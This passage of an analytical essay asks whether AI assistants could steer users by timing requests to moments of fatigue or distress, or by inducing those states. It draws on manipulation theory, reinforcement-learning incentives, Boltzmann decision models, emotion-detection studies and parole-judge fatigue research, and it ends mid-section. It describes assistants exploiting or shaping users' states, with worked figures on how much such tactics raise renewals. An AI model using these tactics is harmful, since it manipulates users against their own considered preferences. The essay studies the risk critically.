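# Can an AI assistant steer its users by making them less deliberate?

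## The difference between persuading users and changing the state they decide in

An AI assistant can influence users' choices through what it says and when it says it. People who are tired, rushed or upset may weigh their options less carefully. An assistant whose operator profits from users' choices could take advantage of this by asking them to choose at such moments, or could go further and put them in that state first. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists mostly discuss such behaviour as manipulation, though they disagree about where manipulation begins and whether a machine without intentions can do it.

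### Three ways to sell one renewal

Dana is a hypothetical user who pays 120 dollars a year for online photo storage. Her plan runs out on Friday, and she has hardly used it since spring. On Monday she tells a general-purpose assistant that she can't decide whether to renew. The assistant's operator collects a commission on every renewal.

The assistant can give Dana reasons. It can tell her that she has 300 gigabytes of pictures on the service, that a competitor charges 90 dollars, that moving everything would take an evening, and that the assistant's operator earns money if she stays. She can check each claim and weigh it against what she cares about.

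The assistant can also wait until Dana is less deliberate. Suppose it has records of her agreeing to more things late in the evening, after long stretches of paperwork. It doesn't raise the subject on Monday, but waits until 11:40 p.m. on Wednesday, when she has just spent two hours on her tax return. It may use exactly the same wording it would have used on Monday. This is *state exploitation*, which means detecting a state the user is already in and timing a request to it, without having caused that state.

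The assistant can also create the state itself. On Wednesday afternoon, when Dana is rested and calm, it tells her that her family photos are at risk, starts a countdown, sends two reminders in ten minutes and then shows her a large Renew button. This is *state shaping*, which means acting to put a user into a particular state before or while they choose. Alarming her is only one way to do this. Asking her forty tedious questions about her settings before offering the renewal might also work, by tiring her.

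*Deliberation* here means comparing the options in light of one's own aims before choosing. A *less deliberate state* is a temporary condition, such as fatigue, hurry or strong emotion, in which a person does this less carefully than usual. *Steering* means raising the chance that a user makes the choice the assistant's objective favours, which honest advice can also do.

Hurrying Dana does not by itself favour renewing over cancelling, since if flustered she might just as easily close the window. The big Renew button tilts her towards renewing. It is an example of a *push*: a framing, default or appeal that favours one option without giving a reason for it. State shaping is useful for steering when the state makes the push more effective. A rough way to distinguish it from persuasion is to imagine Dana sleeping on the decision. The facts about storage and price would matter just as much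 the next day, but the countdown would probably lose most of its force.

### When a warning is fair

Now suppose the deadline is real, and the company will delete Dana's photos a month after the plan lapses. An assistant that tells her so will make her hurry and will probably make her anxious. It would be odd to object to this, because the anxiety comes from her situation, and she would feel it just as much if she read the contract herself.

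The philosopher Robert Noggle's account of manipulation explains why this seems right. As Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) summarise it in *Online Manipulation*, beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal: beliefs should be true, desires should aim at things we have reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation. To manipulate someone is to move one of these "levers" away from its ideal setting. Concern about photos that really are about to disappear suits the situation. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, make a similar allowance for graphic pictures of what smoking or texting while driving can do, which may give people no new information but do not clearly count as manipulation.

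A true warning can still be unfair, though. Carroll and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to keep you off a plane and tells you about real recent crashes. An assistant could likewise withhold Dana's true deadline until the last hour of Friday, or repeat it six times in an afternoon. Or the operator could set a real deadline that serves no purpose except to rush its customers. Fairness in these cases depends on whether the alarm is in proportion to the danger, and whether Dana gets as much time to think as the facts allow.

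### Accounts of manipulation

Susser and colleagues do not accept Noggle's account. They sort influence by what happens to the target's decision-making. Persuasion, in their narrow sense, appeals openly to a person's capacity for conscious choice, through arguments or through incentives she can refuse. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. An assistant that locked Dana out of her photos until she paid would be coercing her, and she would know it. Manipulation, on their view, is hidden influence. It typically exploits weaknesses in how a person decides, and they worry about it more when it closely fits one particular person's weaknesses.

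State exploitation clearly fits this definition. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document describing how advertisers could reach teenagers when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook denied that the features were for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues call the described practice manipulative beyond doubt, because few teenagers would know why the advertisement had appeared at that moment. Dana, at twenty to midnight, is also unlikely to know the reason for the timing.

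Open pressure is harder to classify. Uber drivers who tried to log off received messages saying that they were, for example, ten dollars short of a round earnings figure. Susser and colleagues judge that this was not manipulative, since nothing about it was hidden and it was barely targeted. They would call it manipulative if Uber secretly timed the messages to a driver's unpaid bills. Dana's countdown is also in plain view, but it might still count as hidden influence, because on their account an influence can also be hidden when it defeats assumptions that people can normally rely on. People assume that a countdown is there to inform them of a limit. If its purpose is to fluster them, they have misunderstood what is happening to them even though they can see the clock.

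Several philosophers think that manipulation can be entirely open, and guilt trips are the usual example. Susser and colleagues answer that if a person knows she is the target of a guilt trip and cannot resist it, she has been coerced, and if she can resist but doesn't, she has acted on a bad reason. They compare her to someone who shouldn't drink and whose friends parade martinis in front of her. If she struggles and gives in, the choice is still hers. This argument is reasonable when the person can think clearly, but less convincing when the influence has impaired her thinking. Dana may see the countdown, suspect what it is for, and renew anyway because she is too rattled to think it through. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman reach a compatible view in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), which argues that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails for emotional tactics such as guilt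 trips.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein's definition of manipulation suits less deliberate states better. He considers an influence manipulative to the extent that it does not sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection and deliberation. Susser and colleagues object, correctly, that "sufficiently" brings in a value judgement. For state shaping, however, a natural standard is how carefully the same person usually decides. We can say that Dana gave her storage plan less reflection than she normally would, and that the assistant caused this, without settling how much reflection a storage plan deserves.

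Carroll and colleagues set out four things that a definition of manipulation might include, without settling on one definition. An *incentive* exists when influencing people raises the reward a system receives in training. *Intent* exists when one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. *Covertness* is the degree to which people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them. *Harm* is the hardest to define, because someone has to say which changes in a person are bad. Carroll and colleagues point out that making organ donation the default greatly increases registrations, and many people would call that a benefit even though it works through inertia. Similarly, an assistant might frighten a man into a check-up that saves his life. Whether an assistant has shaped someone's state is a separate question from whether the person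 ends up worse off, so a test that measures only outcomes will miss some cases of this influence.

### How training can produce this without anyone intending it

Susser and colleagues also hold that manipulation must be intentional, but an assistant that learned its behaviour in training may have no such intention.

A *policy* is the rule a system uses to choose its next action from what it has observed so far. A chat assistant's policy produces the next message given the conversation. A *reward* is a number that scores how good the outcome was. In *reinforcement learning*, the system tries actions and receives rewards, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make actions that led to higher rewards more likely.

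Researchers usually write such problems down as a *Markov decision process*. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, set one out for recommender systems, the software that chooses which posts or videos a person sees next. It has five parts:

- a set of states;
- a set of actions;
- a reward function;
- a transition function, which gives the probability of each next state once the system has taken a certain action in the current one;
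- a discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count compared with immediate ones.

For Dana's assistant, the state could be the conversation and her account history, an action is a message, and the reward is 1 if she renews and 0 if she doesn't.

"State" in this technical sense means what the system has on record, not Dana's state of mind. Kasirzadeh and Evans illustrate the difference with two students who have clicked on the same three articles about campus politics. Alice clicked because she is interested in politics, and Bob because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender's records of them are identical. The system's actions can change what a user cares about, even though the record doesn't include it. The same is true of moods. Dana's assistant may have no entry for "anxious", but it can still learn in training that renewals go up after certain messages.

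The *horizon* is how many future steps the training objective counts when it scores an action. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Dana renews with probability 0.3 if the assistant just asks, and with probability 0.45 if it sends an alarming message before asking. The alarming message earns no reward by itself. With a horizon of one step, the message scores 0 and asking scores 0.3, so training favours asking. With a horizon of two steps and a discount factor of 0.9, sending the message first scores 0.9 × 0.45, or about 0.41, so training favours the message.

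A system that optimizes over a longer horizon has more room to shape users' states. Carroll and colleagues give the example of addiction, which no recommender can cause in a single step. A short horizon doesn't rule out state shaping, however, since one message can both alarm users and ask them for something. Carroll and colleagues find it plausible that angry posts and clickbait spread partly because of recommenders that optimize only one step ahead. Platforms have considered longer-term measures partly to get rid of clickbait, but Carroll and colleagues note that this, ironically, makes possible slower kinds of manipulation that are harder to spot.

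The reward often comes from people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, developers collect people's judgements of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those judgements, and use its predictions as the reward. *User-feedback training* uses signals from the assistant's own users, such as ratings or time spent. In both cases, whatever influences people's responses also influences the reward. Carroll and colleagues suggest that language models may sound authoritative even when they are wrong because a confident tone won over the people rating them. Models can also learn manipulation by imitating text written by people, since novels and web pages are full of manipulative characters.

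Nobody has to write "make her anxious" into Dana's assistant. If conversations with a countdown ended in renewal more often during training, the algorithm will have made countdowns more frequent, and that fully explains the behaviour. An incentive does not guarantee this result, since training may be too short or the data too limited for the system to find the tactic. A system may also send a single alarming message while trying things out at random. Carroll and colleagues reserve the word "intent" for systems that send such messages systematically, whenever doing so makes renewal more likely, and they say explicitly that they are making no claim about machine minds.

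They add that designers remain responsible for what they build. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) puts the argument in legal terms. A court could consider the designer's intention or ask, as in negligence, whether the harm was foreseeable. The article concedes that intention becomes complicated once a deep learning system acts independently of its maker. Foreseeability seems the better test, because a company that rewards its assistant for subscription renewals can work out what the assistant might learn.

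### Where the idea came from

Legal scholars described much the same mechanism long before chat assistants existed. In *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, Hanson and Kysar (1999) criticized their colleagues for treating consumers' biases as fixed. They argued that sellers can affect "the presence and force of cognitive biases" and will do so whenever it is profitable. They called the result market manipulation. Competition drives out firms that fail to profit from consumers' weaknesses, so the surviving firms behave as if they had read the psychology, whether or not anyone there has. This is close to the account of training given above, with reward in place of profit and policies in place of firms.

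Some of Hanson and Kysar's examples are clear cases of changing the state people decide in. Cookie shops, for instance, vent baking smells into shopping malls to make passers-by hungry. Hanson and Kysar drew on the economist George Loewenstein's theory that people act impulsively when hunger, pain or emotion is intense. They used such cases to illustrate what one should expect from sellers. They gathered evidence in a companion article the same year, which covered practices in supermarkets and gas stations, fear-based advertising and, at greatest length, the cigarette industry.

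A baking smell reaches everyone in the mall alike, but Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, argued that digital commerce would let firms find and even trigger weaknesses in individuals. He imagined an advertiser able to count how many decisions a person had made that day or read their emotional state, and a dieter whose phone buzzes with an offer from the nearest donut shop just when he is least able to refuse. These are examples of state exploitation, but Calo also thought firms would be able to create the vulnerability themselves. In a line that Susser and colleagues quote, he wrote that they would be able to "create suckers, rather than waiting for one to be born". Part of this literature went on to study dark patterns, which are interface designs that benefit the operator by leading people to choices they would not otherwise make. A seller can read and respond to a customer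 more closely in conversation than by text message. Rosenberg (2026), in *AI-powered Augmented Reality as a Threat Vector for Human Manipulation*, describes a fictional short film in which a virtual waiter reads the faces of a family at dinner and adjusts its sales pitch to each of them. He uses the film to warn about what such agents could do.

In Calo's account, people at the firms were still in control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described a danger that doesn't depend on such people in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019) podcast interview, he traced the danger to what he calls the "standard model" of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine pursues nothing else. He gave social media as an example of harm already under way. According to the book, an algorithm that maximises clicks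 does better by changing people so that their clicks are easier to predict than by just learning what they like. Russell repeated the claim in a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*. A forum post, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, quotes the passage and calls the claim bold and surprising. In the passage, Russell infers the algorithm's behaviour from its objective, which doesn't establish what real recommenders have done.

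Carroll, Dragan, Russell and colleagues argued in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) that training over long horizons gives a system a direct incentive to shift users' preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. Kasirzadeh and Evans formally defined user tampering, in which a system changes the user to earn more reward later.

Most of this work is about lasting changes in what people want or believe. State shaping can work without such changes. If Dana doesn't consult her views on photo storage for ten minutes on a Wednesday afternoon, it can affect her decision even though those views stay the same.

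## How an assistant can model a user whose decision quality varies

Dana's views on photo storage can stay the same all week while her choice changes with the time of day. To predict that change, an assistant has to separate what she prefers from how closely her choices follow her preferences. Computer scientists have a standard way of doing this, which they originally developed so that robots and language models could learn what people want by watching what they do, even when people make mistakes.

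### The Boltzmann choice rule

The standard model is *Boltzmann rationality*. Each option has a *utility*, a number for how much the person wants it, and the chance of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp is the exponential function. For a choice between two options A and B, this works out as

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (utility of A − utility of B))).

The number β is the person's *decision quality*. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) explains that a person with β = 0 chooses uniformly at random, and that as β grows their choices approach the best ones available. For values in between, people make fewer mistakes when a lot is at stake than when the options are close, because the chance of a mistake depends as much on the size of the utility gap as on β.

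Most researchers treat β as a constant. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) replaces it with a function β(s), so decision quality can differ between states. Lerner's states are situations in a task, such as a position on a grid or a moment in a cooking game, though he notes that some cases call for a changing measure of the person's attention, knowledge and mood. We can apply the idea to Dana by letting the state include how tired, hurried or upset she is.

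Lerner's paper sets out the mathematics, but its only results come from simulated people in a small grid world. He says he failed to run the human experiments he had planned. His model is therefore a convenient way to write the idea down, and whether real states lower β is still an empirical question. He suggests that a helpful machine could use the model to steer towards situations the person handles well, and that an opponent in a game could use it to calculate the best response to the person's weaknesses. An assistant with a good estimate of β(s) could likewise lead Dana either away from or into the situations in which she decides badly.

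### Noisy users and steerable users

Suppose that on reflection Dana would rather let her plan lapse (option A) than renew it (option B), and that the difference is worth 2 units of utility to her. The assistant adds a push towards renewing, such as the large Renew button, worth 0.8 units. Suppose also that the push acts outside her deliberation, so that its strength doesn't depend on β. Then

P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(2β − 0.8)).

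With the push, Dana renews 23% of the time at β = 1 and 57% at β = 0.25. Without it, she renews 12% and 38% of the time, respectively. The last column of the table shows the results if β also scales the push.

| Decision quality (β) | No push | Push acts outside deliberation | β scales the push too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 23% | 23% |
| 0.4 | 31% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.25 | 38% | 57% | 43% |
| 0 | 50% | 69% | 50% |

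A low β by itself only makes Dana's choices more random. As β falls, her probability of renewing approaches one half but never exceeds it. With the push, it exceeds one half once β drops below 0.4.

This result depends on the assumption that the push acts outside deliberation. Dana might instead treat the big button as a small piece of evidence that renewing is sensible, in which case tiredness would weaken its influence along with that of her other considerations. She would then renew 43% of the time at β = 0.25 and never more than half the time, even at β = 0. The Boltzmann rule therefore doesn't determine whether a tired person is easier to steer or only noisier. The assumption seems plausible for a default that works by inertia, but less so for a clever framing, which a very tired user might not take in at all.

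An experiment could distinguish the two versions by sometimes reversing the push, so that it favours letting the plan lapse. Under both versions, a rested Dana's renewal rate differs by 17 percentage points between the two pushes. When she is tired (β = 0.25), the difference grows to 36 points if the push acts outside deliberation and shrinks to 9 if β scales the push. Measuring only whether tired people make more mistakes would not distinguish the two versions.

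Even without a push, lowering β triples Dana's renewals, from 12% to 38%, because it makes her choices more random and she was unlikely to renew in the first place. This works best when there are few options, since a random choice among twenty plans would land on any given one only 5% of the time. It also works only on users who would rather not renew. If Dana preferred renewing by 2 units, the same fall in β, with the same push, would cut her renewals from 94% to 79%. An assistant rewarded for renewals therefore gains by making reluctant users less deliberate and loses by doing it to willing ones, so it would benefit from telling them apart.

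### Failures with a direction of their own

A low β in the Boltzmann rule favours no particular option, but economists who study addiction and impulsive behaviour have proposed models in which people err in a specific direction.

Bernheim and Rangel (2002), in *Addiction and Cue-Conditioned Cognitive Processes*, describe a person who is in one of two modes when choosing whether to take a drug. In the "cold" mode, the person considers every option and foresees the consequences. In the "hot" mode, they take the drug regardless of their preferences. Cues such as a smell or a television commercial can trigger the hot mode, and the probability of this depends on what the person is doing and tends to rise with past use. The person's preferences are the same in both modes, so taking the drug in the hot mode can be a mistake by their own standards. *Addiction and Cue-Triggered Decision Processes*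 (2004), the published version of the theory, has as its first premise that addicts' use is frequently a mistake of this kind.

If a cue put Dana into a hot mode with probability p, and she always renewed in that mode, her chance of renewing would be p + (1 − p) × 0.12. A cue that worked half the time would raise it to 56%, almost the same as low β combined with a push. The assistant would not need a separate push, because the cue would both cause the lapse in judgement and lead her to renew. But a cue works only for the behaviour that experience has linked it to, whereas a push could move Dana towards either option if she were merely noisy.

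The person in this model also takes precautions. They start each period in the cold mode, aware of what cues do to them, and choose between a tempting activity such as a party, a duller one with fewer cues, and rehabilitation. Someone who plans to abstain expects a payoff of

u + p × b + δ × [(1 − p) × V(less addicted) + p × V(more addicted)],

where u is the payoff from the activity without the drug, b is the immediate benefit of using it, δ discounts the future, and V is the value of starting the next period less or more addicted. The higher the future cost of a lapse, the more pleasure the person will give up to make p smaller. Dana could similarly mute her assistant after ten in the evening. The Boltzmann rule contains nothing like this, so it will tend to exaggerate what an assistant can gain from users who have learned its habits.

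The hot mode probably doesn't apply to photo storage. Bernheim and Rangel base it on evidence that addictive substances act directly on the brain's dopamine system, and they suggest that p may be zero for substances that affect the same mechanisms less strongly. The hot mode is more likely to apply to a gambling app.

Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *Animal Spirits* gives a less extreme account. It treats behaviour as the outcome of two interacting systems, a deliberative one that assesses options against broad goals and an affective one that covers emotions and drives. It examines what shifts their relative influence. A much simplified version of this idea gives a reason for the formula used above. If Dana's preference for letting the plan lapse belongs to the deliberative system and the push appeals to the affective one, then 2β − 0.8 describes a person whose deliberation has lost influence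 while her emotions have kept theirs.

It also suggests a second way to steer her. Suppose an alarming message leaves β at 1 but triples the strength of the push, to 2.4. Dana then renews 60% of the time, even though she gives her own preference its full weight. Fatigue might lower β while fright strengthens the push, so an assistant or researcher who measured only β would miss the effect of fright. A strong emotional influence is not always an error, however. Loewenstein and O'Donoghue's *The Heat of the Moment* (2007) cautions against seeing emotions as entirely bad for decisions, and Dana's worry is reasonable if her photos really are about to disappear.

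Anyone trying to learn what people want can go wrong by treating systematic mistakes as random noise. Chan and colleagues simulated people with various biases, such as short-sightedness and excessive optimism, and had a program infer their preferences from their behaviour. When the program treated biased people as noisy, it could do worse than if it had made no inference at all. When it had the right model of the bias, it sometimes learned more than it could from perfectly rational people. In one example, a far-sighted driver behaves the same way whether or not they like speed, but a short-sighted driver who likes speed starts to overtake when it is unwise, which reveals the preference. These results come from simulations, but they give some reason to think that predictable mistakes would help an assistant learn a user's preferences more than random ones would.

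### Estimating decision quality

An assistant can't infer β from choices alone, because β and utility enter the rule only as a product. If Dana renews half the time, she may be exhausted or indifferent. Lerner's model has the same problem. The numbers describing a person's goals and those describing their decision quality enter his formula symmetrically, so one person's data can't show which is which. He addresses this by pooling data from several people who pursue the same goal with different levels of skill.

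Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, avoid the problem by giving people a known goal and finding the β that makes their choices most likely. With two options, the estimate is ln(right choices / wrong choices) divided by the utility gap. Suppose an assistant offers Dana identical plans at two prices, and the price difference is worth 2 units of utility to her. If she picks the cheaper plan 88 times out of 100 in the morning and 62 out of 100 at midnight, her β is about 1 in the morning and 0.25 at midnight.

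Ghosal and colleagues tried this with seven people in a simple navigation game. The participants compared pairs of routes almost perfectly but did worse when they had to demonstrate a route with deliberately slippery controls. Decision quality thus depends on the task as well as the person, and an interface can lower it without affecting anyone's mood. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to give someone a known goal outside an experiment. In simulations, they also found that a single β carried over well from one goal to another for short-sighted people but poorly for over-optimistic ones. Dana's β for comparing prices may not predict much about how she handles a countdown.

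Overestimating β is more harmful than underestimating it. Suppose the assistant thinks it equally likely that Dana prefers renewing by 2 units or letting the plan lapse by 2 units, and she then renews once at midnight without being pushed. If the assistant assumes β = 1, it should become 88% confident that she wants the plan. If her true β is 0.25, only 62% confidence is justified. Even an honest assistant will therefore tend to misread late-night mistakes as preferences if it ignores fatigue.

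Response times can help an assistant tell why a user's β is low. Psychologists often describe quick choices with the *drift-diffusion model*, in which a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses once the balance of evidence reaches a threshold. In the model's simplest form, the chance of picking the better option follows the same curve as in the Boltzmann rule, and β is proportional to both the threshold and the rate of gathering evidence. Someone in a hurry may lower the threshold, while someone tired may gather evidence more slowly. Cutting either the threshold or the rate to a quarter would take Dana's β from 1 to 0.25, but she would decide in about a twelfth of the time with the lower threshold and take nearly 30% longer with the slower rate. A fast answer can also mean that the question was easy, so response times are most useful alongside a record of mistakes.

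Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, mention earlier work that adjusts β using signals such as clicks and time spent. Their own method asks a language model to judge each choice. The judge estimates the probability D that a known bias influenced the choice, and the researchers set

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D))),

where θ is the level of suspicion at which β falls to one half and k controls how sharply it falls. With k = 10 and θ = 0.5, a choice with D = 0.2 has a β of 0.95, and a choice with D = 0.8 has a β of 0.05. They use these values to give suspect feedback less weight in training.

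On a set of 205 questions about textbook biases, ChatGPT 5.2 Thinking scored the biased answer in a pair as more biased 98% of the time. A much smaller model managed 82% on a larger set, after the researchers corrected it with twenty labelled examples of each bias. However, the researchers constructed the "human" choices themselves, and every question had an answer that counted as unbiased. The judge is used to detect a recognisable error in the answer and is given no information about whether the person was tired. It would be of little use with Dana, since renewing a storage plan is not in itself an error.

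### Inferring a user's state from text, voice and timing

An assistant could also try to read Dana's state directly. The simplest way is to ask a language model. *EmoLLM*, for instance, uses a prompt that has a model rate the emotional state in a user's text from 1, for highly distressed or overwhelmed, to 5, for clearly positive or relieved. (*EmoLLM* (2026) is a study of emotional reasoning in language models.)

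Models also hold such information internally. *Decoding Emotion in the Deep* (Zhang and Zhong, 2025) used small classifiers, called *probes*, to read emotions from the internal activity of several language models as they processed short posts. With seven categories, guessing would be right 14% of the time. The probe for the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, was right 72% of the time, while the model's own answers were right only 51% of the time. For the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 81% and 79%. The small model therefore contained a good deal of information about emotion that its answers did not reveal. However, another language model had labelled the posts and had rewritten or invented many of them, so the scores measure agreement with that model rather than with what any writer felt.

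In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) studied their company's assistant Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had it write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, then averaged its internal activity over the stories for each emotion to get a pattern they could look for elsewhere. The patterns appeared even when users never named an emotion. For example, a message from someone with no savings and an eviction notice activated the "desperate" pattern. The patterns at the end of a user's message also differed from those just before the model's reply, so the model was not simply preparing to echo the user's mood.

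Some results make these patterns a poor gauge of what a user feels. When a cheerful user reported taking 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol instead of 1,000, the pattern for "terrified" grew stronger, so it reflected the danger of the situation rather than the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting internal record of each speaker's emotional state and found none, though the model could retrieve a person's emotion when the text mentioned that person again. They studied only emotions and presume that models represent fatigue in a similar way.

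Other systems add sensors. *Aura* (2026) describes a system that estimates the probabilities of seven emotional expressions from webcam images and uses them to choose how a language model should adjust its replies. In *Empathic Prompting* (2025), the language model receives the user's words along with a reading of their emotion, its intensity and their arousal. Voice input could add pace, pauses and strain. Rosenberg expects assistants in smart glasses to have continuous access to sound and video, although he offers a scenario and no measurements. An assistant needs no new equipment to track timing, because it already has the hour, the length of the session and the gaps between Dana's messages.

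State exploitation requires only an estimate of the user's current state, but state shaping also requires a way to predict how a message will change it. *Know You Before You Speak* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a health counselling assistant that makes such predictions. In one example, a patient mentions having taken a new medicine for two weeks, and might be anxious about side effects, pleased with their progress or thinking of stopping. The system keeps an estimate of the patient's hidden state and a *transition model*, which gives the probability of each next state after each possible action. It then picks the action that best combines learning more about the patient with getting the responses its designers prefer. The paper reports better outcomes over long conversations on counselling benchmarks. If the preferred response were "yes, renew", the same calculation would favour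 whichever states made renewal likely.

The purpose can also be benign. *Mind2Dialogue* (2026) gives the assistant a simulated user's thoughts and feelings directly, and instructs it to consider the user's long-term goals and to be helpful instead of merely catering to their preferences.

An assistant may not need an explicit model of how a user's decision quality varies, since training could link its internal patterns for haste or distress directly to the decision to make a request. The studies of Claude and Qwen show that some of these patterns exist, but not that a model uses them to choose when to make a request.

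Emotion is also an imperfect guide to decision quality, since Dana might check the price more carefully when worried than when contented. To learn how the two are related, an assistant would need records of what people chose in each state, which an operator that logs conversations and renewals would have. These records can mislead, because people awake at midnight may differ from everyone else in what they want as well as in how well they decide. The operator could remove much of this problem by offering renewals at random times and comparing similar users when rested and when tired.

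## Whether fatigue, urgency and emotional arousal make people easier to steer

If an operator finds that its users choose differently at midnight than in the morning, tiredness may not fully explain the difference. Researchers have made similar comparisons with parole judges, surgeons and nurses, and some of them now think that something other than fatigue explains much of the best-known results.

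Tiredness could change what Dana does in three ways. She could make worse decisions by her own standards, such as paying more for the same storage. She could become less consistent, renewing one night and cancelling the next. Or she could become more compliant, doing what the assistant asks because it asks. These effects can occur together, but an assistant rewarded for renewals gains most from compliance, which most studies of fatigue don't measure.

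### Judges before and after lunch

Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions*, studied 1,112 rulings, most of them on parole, that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days. Each judge heard between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and stopped twice to eat. The judges granted about 65% of requests at the start of the day and after each break, but almost none by the end of each session.

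Danziger and colleagues suggested that making repeated decisions tired the judges, so they fell back on the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he was. Approvals did take more work, averaging 7.4 minutes against 5.2 for refusals, and their written rulings were nearly twice as long. But nobody measured how tired the judges were, and a meal break provides food and perhaps a better mood as well as rest.

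Even at face value, this result doesn't show that fatigue makes people more compliant, because the supposedly tired judges refused the prisoners' requests. If Dana behaved like the judges, she would be less likely to buy a new plan late at night and more likely to let an automatic renewal go through. Danziger and colleagues cite a study of German car buyers that fits this reading. The buyers chose their car's features one after another, and they accepted the manufacturer's default more often later in the sequence, particularly after choices among many alternatives. That comes closer to steering, because the manufacturer picks the defaults and could also pick the order.

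Researchers soon questioned the parole result, partly because the effect was so large. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, expressed it as an *odds ratio*. The odds of approval are the chance of approval divided by the chance of refusal, so a fall from 65% to 5% cuts the odds by a factor of 35. That ratio corresponds to a *d* of 1.96, where *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. Psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Lakens (2017), in *impossibly hungry judges*, also found the size of the effect hard to believe.

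Glöckner showed that a judge who never tires could produce much of the pattern. He simulated 10,000 cases in random order, 36% of which deserved approval, and gave approvals and refusals the average lengths that Danziger and colleagues had reported. His judge worked in one-hour sessions and postponed any case that would run over. With five minutes left, only 12% of the approvals were short enough to fit, compared with 46% of the refusals, so approvals made up about 13% of the cases the judge could still finish. The simulated approval rate started each session at about 45% and fell steeply towards the end.

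This explanation requires the judge to have some idea of how long the next case will take, and Danziger and colleagues say that the judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. When Glöckner simulated judges without this foresight, the approval rate fell by only about 15 percentage points. It fell because he left out the last 5% of cases in each session, as the original analysis had, and let each ruling depend slightly on the one before. He concedes that scheduling can't explain everything, especially the high approval rate first thing in the morning. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard interviewed people involved in the hearings and reported that prisoners without a lawyer, who win parole less often, usually went last. Danziger and colleagues replied that the decline remained when they allowed for this.

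Two of the original researchers have since returned to the same parole system with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings from 82 days and kept the cases at the end of each session. The approval rate fell from about 60% to about 30%, an odds ratio of roughly 3.5, which is a tenth of the original. They tested several of Glöckner's predictions and found little sign that judges were aiming for a particular session length. The decline also remained when they accounted for lawyers in several ways. Case order therefore probably has some effect in these courts, though a much smaller one than the famous graph suggests.

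Meier and colleagues also provide rare evidence that late decisions were worse as well as different. Prisoners had little control over their place in the queue, so those heard early and late should have been alike on average. Those heard early were more likely to be free sooner and less likely to return to prison by 2013. If the comparison is sound, the extra refusals late in a session led to more reoffending, which is presumably the opposite of what the judges wanted.

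### Attempts to replicate ego depletion

Danziger and colleagues drew on the theory of *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control uses up a limited mental resource. In the usual experiment, some people first do a task that demands self-control while others do an easy version, and then everyone does a second demanding task. If the theory is right, the first group should do worse on the second task, and forty tedious questions about her settings could wear Dana down.

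The published experiments once seemed to support this strongly. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their earlier analysis of these experiments found an average *d* of 0.62. But journals tend to publish positive results, and when other researchers corrected for this, the effect shrank to nearly nothing. Hagger and Chatzisarantis then led a replication in 23 laboratories with more than 2,100 participants, using a method and analysis fixed in advance. Glöckner gives the result as a *d* of 0.04, not statistically distinguishable from zero. *Searching for the bottom of the ego well* also reports failing to find the effect in data from Many Labs 3, a different collaboration.

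Defenders of the theory blame the tasks. In the replication, participants had to cross out the letter *e* according to complicated rules. *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (Dang, 2016) points out that participants in the original version first got into the habit of crossing out every *e* and then had to resist it. The replication left out the habit, so it may not have demanded much self-control. Vohs and colleagues later ran another large test at several sites, but *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion* (Englert and Bertrams, 2021) argues that it could not settle the question either way.

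Dang's objection is reasonable, but it gives little reason to think an assistant could deplete its users' self-control. If researchers who set out to do this in a few minutes have such trouble, a tedious questionnaire is unlikely to do better. The questionnaire might still steer people by making them impatient. Dana may be so keen to finish that she accepts whatever is on the screen, even if her self-control isn't depleted, and the car buyers may have done the same.

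### Nurses at the end of a shift

A full day's work should be more tiring than a laboratory task. Doctors have prescribed more antibiotics and opioids later in the day. At one Swedish orthopaedic clinic, the share of patients scheduled for surgery fell from about 40% to 20% over a half-day shift. Many researchers have attributed such patterns to *decision fatigue*, the idea that making decisions lowers the quality of later ones.

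Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, tested for decision fatigue in 231,076 calls to a Swedish medical advice line, where 174 nurses rated how urgently each caller needed care. The journal accepted the researchers' plan before they had access to the data, so they could not adjust their analysis to get a particular answer. They expected tired nurses to give higher urgency ratings, to be on the safe side, and to fall back more often on their usual rating for that kind of complaint.

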